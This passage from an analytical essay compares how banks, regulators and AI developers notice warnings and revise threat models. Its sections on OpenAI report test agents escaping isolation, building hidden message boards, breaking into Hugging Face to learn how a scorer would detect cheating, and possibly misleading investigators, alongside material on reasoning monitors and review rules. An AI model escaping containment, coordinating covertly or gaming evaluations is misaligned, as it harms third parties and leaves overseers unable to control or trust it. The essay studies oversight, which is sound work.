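The supervisors called their work an interim assessment and noted that they had finished it before the turmoil ended. They had judged firms on results up to the end of 2007, when all eleven could still raise enough money to operate. The Senior Supervisors Group's follow-up, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*, describes how the events of 2008 exposed firms that depended too heavily on uninterrupted access to financing. A firm could have looked well managed in the first assessment and still have had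 that weakness.

The finding about timing is probably the most reliable, because dated minutes and memos can show when managers first discussed a risk, regardless of what happened to the firm afterward.

### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

A bank's internal auditor may only be able to advise, but its regulator can demand changes. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had that power over Silicon Valley Bank and used it too slowly. The Californian bank served many venture-backed start-ups, and its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It failed on 10 March 2023, and the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision the following month.

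Two risks made each other worse. The bank held a large amount in securities that would lose value if interest rates rose, and its deposits were mostly too large for deposit insurance to cover in full. A simplified bank might have $92 billion of deposits and $8 billion of its own capital. If it puts half of its $100 billion into bonds with a duration of 6, a rise of three percentage points in interest rates costs it about 18% of their value, or $9 billion, which is more than its capital. If the depositors stay, the bank can wait until the bonds repay in full, although it may have to pay depositors more interest in the meantime. If they withdraw their money, it has to sell the bonds and take the loss. Depositors without full insurance therefore have a reason to withdraw as soon as they suspect others will.

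Silicon Valley Bank's managers protected it against falling interest rates and removed hedges against rising ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. The bank also failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. In both areas, it changed its assumptions to lower the measured risk rather than fully dealing with the risk.

When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices that a bank must fix something. In the Federal Reserve's list, 13 concerned computer systems, data or information security; six concerned liquidity (the ability to meet withdrawals); and one, from November 2022, concerned interest-rate risk. Supervisors had marked 12 of the 31 for immediate attention, but not the one on interest rates.

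A long list of findings like this one can hide the main risk. The bank's managers could have resolved 24 of the 31 findings and reported that 77% of the work was complete while all seven findings on liquidity and interest rates remained open.

In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk but did not issue a finding in those examinations. During 2022 they discussed a dedicated review of this risk, then postponed it until the third quarter of 2023 (Kitco, 2023). They planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they had finished the downgrade.

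Supervisors were just as slow to downgrade the bank's governance. In November 2021 a new, more specialized team issued the six liquidity findings and considered a downgrade. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* explains that staff in Washington instead let the team skip that year's rating so that it could gather enough support for a downgrade. The team examined the bank's governance in early 2022, reported serious weaknesses in May and issued the downgrade in August, nine months after first considering it.

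The supervisors had understandable reasons for caution. The previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, and the new team wanted more evidence before contradicting that rating. Supervisors also thought the bank's strong profits and lack of losses so far partly offset its weaknesses. This resembles the mistake in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, where people gave a manager credit for avoiding a failure by luck.

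Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. In 2021, staff told the bank to expect a formal agreement about its technology problems. They then dropped the matter, without any senior official rejecting it, because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

The officials who checked the supervisors did not catch the problem either. In 2022 the Federal Reserve Board gave a "Strong" rating to large-bank supervision at its San Francisco branch, which oversaw Silicon Valley Bank. Board staff specifically praised the team responsible for the bank.

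The bank failed in much less time than any of these procedures took. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold securities and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after that. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, before the second wave of withdrawals could finish. Supervisors who waited for large withdrawals as proof would have had about a day to act.

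The Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser approach to supervision that followed a 2018 law. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, disagreed and put more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate increases. Both explanations can be true to a degree, since rising rates can cause the losses while weak supervision leaves a bank exposed to them. But an institution reviewing itself has an interest in how much weight each explanation gets. A separate review by the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) also found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth.

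The inspector general had found the same pattern in 2011. In a review of 35 bank failures, many examiners had identified the key risks but had not acted on them strongly or quickly enough, as the Federal Reserve acknowledged in its own review. This evidence has the same weakness as the comparison of eleven firms, because it includes only banks that failed. Measuring how much a slow response matters would also require counting the banks that had similar findings and a similarly slow response but survived.

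### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer accompanying technical report show what staff noticed and how they responded.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What happened next |
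|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow. | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and to agents using a message board. | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. |
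| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an internal software service had been compromised. | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and added restrictions. |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed. |
| 11–13 July | | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident. | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data. |
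| 19–20 July | Another OpenAI alert led to an investigation. | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and began stopping the evaluations. |

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, responded and told the public before OpenAI knew that it was involved. OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack (Willison, 2026).

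The decision on 27 June is easier to understand given that this evaluation asked models to find and exploit security flaws. Some alarming activity was normal, so an on-call responder could reasonably have seen the alert as part of the test. But the responders had also found agents communicating through an unapproved channel. This was evidence against an assumption behind the whole arrangement, that agents working on separate tasks would stay separate.

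In early July, staff fixed the part of the problem they recognized. They blocked a known weakness, removed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. Within a day of the restart, agents had built a new one. In Argyris's terms, the staff's repair was single-loop learning because it left the underlying plan in place.

OpenAI later said that behavior like this does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident. This may be why the warning did not change the plan. A security engineer would have seen the July problem as a compromised server that someone could clean and return to service. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, might have worried more about why the agents had compromised the server, which rebuilding it would not change. These two views lead to different decisions about whether to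 restart.

OpenAI's best tool for noticing the behavior was software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but the company was not running it on these evaluations. It had concentrated this monitoring on staff's use of coding agents and also covered many of its largest training runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company also says it used what it learned in the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior. A monitor tuned on a known incident should detect it but may do less well on the next one.

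OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report it wrote "could have". "Should have" implies that people fell short of what was reasonable, while "could have" implies only that a different outcome was possible.

Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked independent investigators to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. The decisions in May and June and the response on 5 July fall outside that period, so the main evidence about them is OpenAI's own account.

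### Hindsight and false alarms

People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Post-mortems encourage this because investigators start from a failure and search backward for warnings. They rarely look at similar warnings that no failure followed.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 alerts a year, and five of them are the start of a serious incident. An on-call engineer recognizes 80% of the serious alerts and mistakes 5% of the harmless ones for serious.

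| | Judged serious | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real incident | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless | 50 | 945 | 995 |

Of the 54 alerts the engineer judges serious, only four, or about 7%, are real. If she stops work for each of the 54, she will stop it needlessly 50 times a year. Investigators who later examine the one real alert she dismissed will see that she ignored a warning, but they may never see the 945 alerts she was right to dismiss.

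This is a good defense of the engineer's judgment about any one alert, but it does not show that she should let the work continue. An alert that is probably false can still be worth acting on. If stopping would prevent the whole loss, she should stop when:

**probability that the alert is real × loss from an incident > cost of stopping**

If an incident costs $5 million and a pause costs $50,000, she should pause whenever the probability of an incident is above 1%. Pausing for every alert would be a mistake, because only 0.5% are real, but pausing for the 54 that look serious would be worthwhile, even though 50 of those pauses would prove unnecessary.

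Warnings also become much stronger when someone puts them together. A real incident looks serious to the engineer 80% of the time and a harmless event 5% of the time, so each independent serious-looking signal about the same activity multiplies the odds of a real incident by 16. From starting odds of 5 to 995, one signal raises the probability to 7%, a second to 56%, and a third to 95%. If three people each hold one signal and never compare them, each will conclude, correctly given what they know, that the danger is probably not real.

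OpenAI had signals in late May, late June and early July. At least the first two involved a message board, so the signals were not independent, and multiplying by 16 for each one would overstate their combined strength. Still, someone should have learned more from several related signals than from a single one. The leaders responding in July lacked the information that would have made a compromised server look like part of a longer pattern.

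Of the three cases, the hindsight objection is strongest for UBS, at least on whether the bank could have predicted the crisis. Its competitors and regulators also misjudged the mortgage market, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission accepted that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold. But some competitors had begun to reduce their exposure in the third quarter of 2006, and UBS could have added up its own holdings without a forecast. The total would have shown senior managers how large a bet the bank was making.

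Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank could see that interest rates were rising, that the bank managed interest-rate risk poorly and that most of its deposits were not fully insured. That was enough reason to demand that the bank fix its problems faster, even though supervisors could hardly have predicted that customers would try to withdraw so much in two days.

The objection is weakest for OpenAI. When the internal team saw internet access that the rules did not allow, the isolation had already failed in those cases, so nobody had to predict that it would. Staff still had to judge how serious the failure was, and it would be unfair to expect them to foresee an attack on another company. But pausing one evaluation in June would have been far less disruptive than the pause in training that OpenAI imposed after the incident.

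The incident also gives responders reason to assume that an alert is more likely to be real. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. If 5 in 1,000 alerts were real before and 20 in 1,000 are now, the chance that one serious-looking signal reflects a real incident rises from 7% to 25%.

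A company can make its decisions easier to judge fairly by recording them as it makes them. Whoever allows work to continue after a serious alert can write down how likely a real problem seems, why continuing is worth the risk, and what further observation would change the decision. Reviewers can then examine a random sample of these records, including cases that ended well. If alerts that staff gave a 5% chance of being real turn out to be real a quarter of the time, staff are underestimating the risk, which no single post-mortem could show.

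### Channels for dissent

Someone who disagrees with a decision to continue needs a way to reach a person who can reverse it. The chain of command is often a poor route because the warning may have to pass through the managers whose plan it threatens. The Senior Supervisors Group found that some of the better-performing firms in 2007 removed layers of management as events unfolded so that staff could reach senior managers more directly.

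Independence alone does not ensure that a warning changes the plan. UBS's research analysts worked separately from its trading desks and published their doubts about subprime mortgages for the bank's clients. That separation left them free to be pessimistic, but it did not give them a say in how many CDOs the bank kept. At firms that avoided large losses, risk managers were independent and also dealt directly with the heads of the businesses. However, a risk manager who works with traders every day may start to share their assumptions.

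The number of people who must agree also affects whether a warning leads to action. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had kept gathering evidence in a culture that relied on consensus. If five officials must all approve a downgrade and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the downgrade goes ahead only about a third of the time. If any one of the five can impose a temporary measure, someone will almost always do so. Requiring unanimous approval suits decisions that are hard to reverse, but an organization that can tolerate many unnecessary pauses can let any one official impose a short one.

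Even a reasonable objection can keep people from acting on a warning if nobody has to resolve the objection by a set date. This happened to the instructions Bert Dunn proposed before the Three Mile Island accident.

Staff may turn to outsiders when internal channels fail, or because their job involves working with them. This can bring safety into conflict with confidentiality. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

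The researchers dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who was right. An AI developer has good reasons to protect some information, including details of unreleased models and unfixed security flaws, and concern for safety does not entitle an employee to share everything. But a company could enforce a confidentiality rule selectively against people whose views it dislikes. To judge whether that happened, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rules were at the time, and how the company had treated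 similar breaches by people who were not critics.

The dismissals could make remaining staff less likely to report problems even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because staff will judge what is safe to say from what they know of the case. Suppose ten employees notice a problem and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. There is then a 97% chance that at least one will. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to 40%. If only two employees notice the problem, the same reduction lowers the overall chance from 51% to 10%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, which is optimistic because people who hear the same story about a dismissal may all stay quiet.

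A company can reduce the conflict by agreeing on written rules before a dispute begins. The rules can name the outside evaluators whom staff may contact, list the information staff may share without asking, and give someone a short deadline to decide about the rest. Employees who follow the rules then have a defense, and the company can cite the rules if it dismisses someone for breaking them.

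## Who reviews the threat model, and what obliges them to

A warning can reach the right person and still leave the threat model unchanged if nobody has a duty to review the model. A review clause creates that duty. Its effect depends on what starts the review, who conducts it, what the reviewers can see, and who has to respond.

The strictest test of a review is whether it caused the company to change its threat model. A company can accept a recommendation by sending a letter, or even spend money and work on changing a control, without changing its account of which routes matter. No published study appears to have compared review designs on this test. The evidence comes from individual cases and from records that reviewers and companies keep about themselves.

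### Reviews on a fixed date

Two sets of rules now require large AI developers to review their frontier safety frameworks on a schedule. In Europe, developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The review intervals for California come from AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

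| Duty | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the whole framework | Every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt the framework | At least once a year |
| Disclose changes to the framework | Give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Report on a model's risks | Before release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | At release |
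| Report on risks from internal use | No separate schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Report serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The EU's obligations have applied since August 2025, but its AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Enforcement starts a year later for models that were already on the market when the obligations began (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk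 AI systems to December 2027 (European Commission).

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can show compliance in other ways. If a company signs, the European Commission mainly checks whether it follows the Code, according to the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. The Commission can request information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

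The Code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a review of the threat model itself. Developers who sign it must assess a fixed list of risks and compile a list of other risks their models could pose, using evidence from incidents and near misses. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached, and state their assumptions. Their yearly assessment must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months.

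SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A framework must describe what would trigger an update, but the developer picks the triggers. The developer must also publish a justification for any "material modification", a term the law does not define (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer that reviews its framework and changes nothing does not have to publish a justification, so outsiders cannot tell a careful review from a cursory one.

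OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. Updates can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security and compliance officers, the general counsel or executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs. OpenAI presents material updates to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes the changes with reasons within 30 days. It assesses the whole framework at least every 12 months.

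Lawyers are well placed to notice a new statute or an approaching deadline, but they are less likely to be the first to notice that AI agents have started cooperating in ways nobody planned. The researchers who might notice this cannot propose an update themselves, so they would have to persuade someone who can.

The Code excuses a developer from the six-monthly report if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. *Propensities* are how a model tends to behave, and *affordances* include its tools and access. OpenAI's version of this exception mentions only material changes in capabilities. If a model gained no new ability but started leaving messages for other agents, the Code would require a new report to the AI Office, while OpenAI's exception might still apply. OpenAI's practice may be stricter than this wording suggests, because it separately promises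 an update whenever something materially undermines its reasons for accepting a model's risks, and its framework is a public summary of a fuller document.

It is too early to know whether scheduled reviews change AI developers' threat models. SB 53 has not yet completed its first year, and California's first public summary of reported incidents is due from January 2027. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and only the first two were more than a year apart. This suggests that an annual deadline would have made little difference to how often Anthropic revised its policy, though it could matter more to a company that would otherwise leave its framework unchanged.

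Reviewing more often can make each review less thorough. Anthropic originally planned a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. Any tight schedule could plausibly have the same effect.

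### Reviews that an event starts

If risks are equally likely to change at any time of year, an annual review takes place six months after the change on average. A review every six months takes place three months after it. Companies can shorten the wait by also agreeing on events that start a review:

**average delay = share of changes that trigger a review × delay after a trigger + remaining share × half the regular interval**

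Suppose a company reviews its threat model once a year and completes any triggered review within a month. If its triggers catch 20% of changes, the average delay before a review is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6, or 5 months. The triggers would have to catch 60% to cut the delay to 3 months, the same average the company would get by reviewing every six months without any triggers. This assumes that a scheduled review would notice the change, which is optimistic if the reviewers only check risks already on their list.

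The Code's broad triggers include near misses involving a developer's own models or similar ones, safeguards that have become less effective, and changes in how people use a model. A developer must also state in advance what conditions would invalidate its case that a model's risks are acceptable, and update its report if any of them occur. These conditions are tripwires, although the Code doesn't call them that. Like the signposts in RAND's method, they work only for assumptions someone has written down.

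SB 53 is much narrower. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. California will therefore collect few of the harmless precursors that a nuclear regulator would want to study.

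Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it has to analyze any publicly released model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model it uses only internally, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed.

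Anthropic itself decides whether an internal model is significantly riskier, and its policy sets no deadline for deciding. If staff took ten weeks to agree that a model was, the analysis could appear more than 14 weeks after they began using it without breaking the policy. One reason for leaving the decision to Anthropic is that outsiders can't assess a model they don't know about. But the people who decide also bear the burden that follows if they find the model riskier.

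The policy partly limits this discretion. Risk Reports must always cover internal models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must also discuss whether the decisions to deploy models internally between reports still seem reasonable. This includes decisions that turned out well, which post-mortems usually miss.

A Risk Report also has to explain how the company chose which threats to assess, and how much risk remains from each after the company's safeguards. Readers need this breakdown of residual risk to see whether the main risk has moved since the previous report.

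The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with the risks from other developers.

Anthropic must get outside review of a whole report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust can request a review at other times. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were sound, so the company could pass this check even if it was focused on the wrong threat.

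In the March 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic committed to reconsidering its whole list of capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards, whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. This trigger suits the problem of moving risks unusually well, because a company that has just strengthened one control has good reason to ask which route is now the weakest. The February 2026 rewrite organized the policy around Risk Reports instead.

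The changelog gives little evidence that particular events caused Anthropic to change its threat models. For example, it records that in May 2026 the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but not how the company found that the old threshold tracked it poorly.

### Investigators with legal powers

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is responsible for investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as serious accidents in other forms of transport. Airlines therefore don't decide whether an accident deserves a review. The board's investigators can inspect wreckage and records and issue subpoenas. Manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts because they know the equipment, but the board's staff do the analysis. Federal law keeps the board's reports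 out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

The NTSB issues recommendations but cannot order anyone to change a control. The secretary of transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to those sent to the department, giving reasons for any refusal. Manufacturers and other recipients have no such legal duty.

By the board's count, recipients have acted favorably on more than 80% of its recommendations. The board follows each one until it judges the response acceptable or gives up, so the figure measures more than whether recipients replied, but it doesn't measure how long they took to act. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began recommending systems that automatically stop a train when its crew misses a signal. Congress required them in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railroads finished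 installing them on the required routes at the end of 2020. In the meantime, the board investigated more than 150 accidents that it believes such systems could have prevented.

The NTSB has also helped change a threat model. Regulators used to assume that the vapor in an aircraft's fuel tank might be explosive at any time, and they relied on keeping every spark away from it. On 17 July 1996, the center tank of TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators never established for certain what ignited the vapor. Five months after the accident, the board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also make the vapor less flammable. Its final report named the reliance on eliminating sparks as a contributing cause.

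The board questioned the assumption that engineers could find every source of ignition. If it had looked only for the faulty wire, the investigation might have led only to better wiring. The FAA accepted the wider account of the danger and in 2008 required airlines to reduce the flammability of many fuel tanks. The rule came nearly twelve years after the board's recommendation, and after FAA engineers had developed a cheaper method. The review does not deserve all the credit, because the rule might have taken much longer without that method.

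### A review board that a department could dismiss

The Cyber Safety Review Board had the same purpose as the NTSB but lacked its powers, including the power to issue subpoenas. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran it. Its members were government officials and private security experts who kept their regular jobs. The president's order called for the board to review the SolarWinds intrusion first, but the board began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

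In 2024 the board reported on a break-in at Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key created in 2016 and used it to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. They got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary's. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion in June 2023. It had paid for detailed logs, and its staff had written a rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes.

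The board found that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after an outage linked to replacing them by hand. Microsoft had not noticed the theft of the key and, when the board reported, still did not know how it had happened. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft later said it had changed its controls by moving its signing keys into dedicated security hardware and replacing them automatically, although the evidence for this is its own statement. It is harder to tell whether the review changed the company's threat model. Microsoft had announced a new security program in November 2023, months before the report, so the intrusion itself may have prompted much of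 the work.

In January 2025 DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A department cannot dissolve the NTSB this way, because Congress established it by law. The dismissals also removed the people best placed to check whether Microsoft and the government had done what the board recommended.

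### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs, so the work at OpenAI can be compared with that standard.

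| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of which they received only on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |

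OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the first signs in May and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would help. The investigators therefore could not judge the threat model that had left OpenAI unprepared for the agents' behavior.

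OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators kept the right to say whether it had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

Time probably limited the investigators more than secrecy did. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take one person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working eight hours a day for six days could read fewer than three million tokens. The investigators relied instead on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

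Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, objected that OpenAI had chosen both the investigators and what they saw. They gave OpenAI credit for inviting anyone, and accepted that it may have had good reasons for the limits. But investigators who depend on invitations have to consider how their work will affect future ones. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged worrying that their report might discourage other companies from calling in outsiders. This affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB avoids much of this problem because companies cannot refuse an investigation.

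Even so, the investigation changed the account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, and that most attacked to learn how the automated scorer might catch them cheating. Observers had believed the agents wanted to steal the answers. A developer that believed this earlier account might respond by hiding the answers better, which would do nothing about agents trying to deceive a scorer. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote that the team's understanding shifted greatly on the last visit, when it received much fuller data. If the investigation had ended after the original two days, its account of the motive might have been wrong.

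Since the attack, OpenAI has required software to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations where models can use tools. When this monitoring raises one of its most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when on-call staff let an evaluation continue.

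It is hard to say how much of this came from the outside review. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says only that the review informed the company's own analysis. The investigators did not examine the fixes. Unlike the secretary of transportation, who must respond to the NTSB, OpenAI has no legal duty to respond to the investigators' findings.

European regulators may learn more from the next incident. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers about two weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. A company that has signed the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and later supply an analysis of the causes. The company writes that analysis itself, but the AI Office can question it. People who work with AI developers can also report possible violations to the office through a confidential channel, so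 the office does not have to wait for the company to decide that something is wrong.

### Watching activity outside the rules

A regulator can review every organization it oversees and still miss harm that has moved elsewhere. This worried financial officials after the 2008 crisis, much of which began in lending outside ordinary banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, has published a yearly report on non-bank finance since 2011, using data from national authorities. The FSB can recommend changes but cannot compel any country to make them.

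The FSB's December 2025 report put non-banks' share of global financial assets at about 51% at the end of 2024, compared with about 49% in the previous edition. This share measures size rather than danger, because it includes ordinary pension funds and insurers. The FSB also calculates a narrower total for activities that could create the same problems as banks. It classifies companies by what they do, such as promising investors quick withdrawals while holding assets that are slow to sell. A company that changes its name or legal form stays in the count if it does the same thing.

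Noticing a risk has not reliably led regulators to guard against it. The FSB had been tracking money market funds, which many investors treat almost like bank accounts, for years before March 2020, when investors rushed to withdraw from some of them and central banks had to support the markets. The FSB proposed reforms in 2021, and in 2023 US regulators required these funds to hold more assets that they could sell quickly. Britain also set a minimum buffer for leveraged pension investments only after a crisis in 2022. In July 2025 the FSB issued recommendations on non-bank borrowing in general, which leave the choice of measures to each country.

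These cases suggest that monitoring helped officials understand where the danger was, but that they changed the controls because of a crisis. The cases may understate the value of monitoring, because if a yearly report leads a regulator to act early enough to prevent a crisis, few people remember the report. Testing this would require comparing countries that acted on the FSB's findings with similar countries that did not.

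The main duties in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, do not apply to companies below a revenue threshold, although legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller developers' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

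The department must review each year who falls under the law, but not what counts as a catastrophic risk. The law counts only harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. If criminals used AI to commit 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. The department would not have to point this out in its yearly review.

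## How AI developers have revised their threat models

The rules requiring AI developers to review their frontier safety frameworks are too new to judge by results, but developers have been revising the frameworks since 2023. The revisions typically changed which harms the company watches for, or how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards apply.

A company may revise its threat model because of new evidence, or because it wants to relax a rule that is about to constrain it. Timing alone doesn't show which, because people rarely examine the wording of a threshold until a model gets close to it, so honest and self-serving revisions tend to happen at the same point. It helps to check whether the company published the observation that changed its mind, and whether the new wording allows a model that the old wording would have restricted.

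In this table, the delay runs from the first known sign of the problem to the revision, unless the entry gives another starting point. The triggers are inferred from the timing and from what each company wrote.

| Date and developer | Change | Stated reason | Apparent trigger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Adds a threshold for AI research, downgrades the one for self-replication, drops fixed tests | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict | Failed measurement | 13 months after version 1.0 |
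| Feb 2025, Google DeepMind 2 | Adds deceptive alignment | Misuse is not the only danger | Research | Unknown |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs, splits the AI research threshold | Shows which abilities need stronger safeguards | Expected capability | None, made in advance |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI 2 | Removes persuasion, adds research categories | Other policies cover persuasion | Unclear | 8 months after a "medium" rating |
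| May 2025, OpenAI | Lets behavior problems block a launch | Tests missed a flattering model | Incident | 1 week |
| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Few employees could steal a model | Cost | 8 days before the standard applied |
| Sep 2025, Google DeepMind 3 | Adds harmful manipulation | New research on manipulation | Research | Unknown |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the pause commitment, nuclear risks and references to cyber operations; adds sabotage by AI | Ambiguous tests, slow governments, safeguards too hard to build alone | Failed measurement, competition | 3 months |
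| Apr 2026, Anthropic 3.1 | Clarifies the AI research threshold | Readers found it ambiguous | Outside criticism | 5 weeks after 3.0 |
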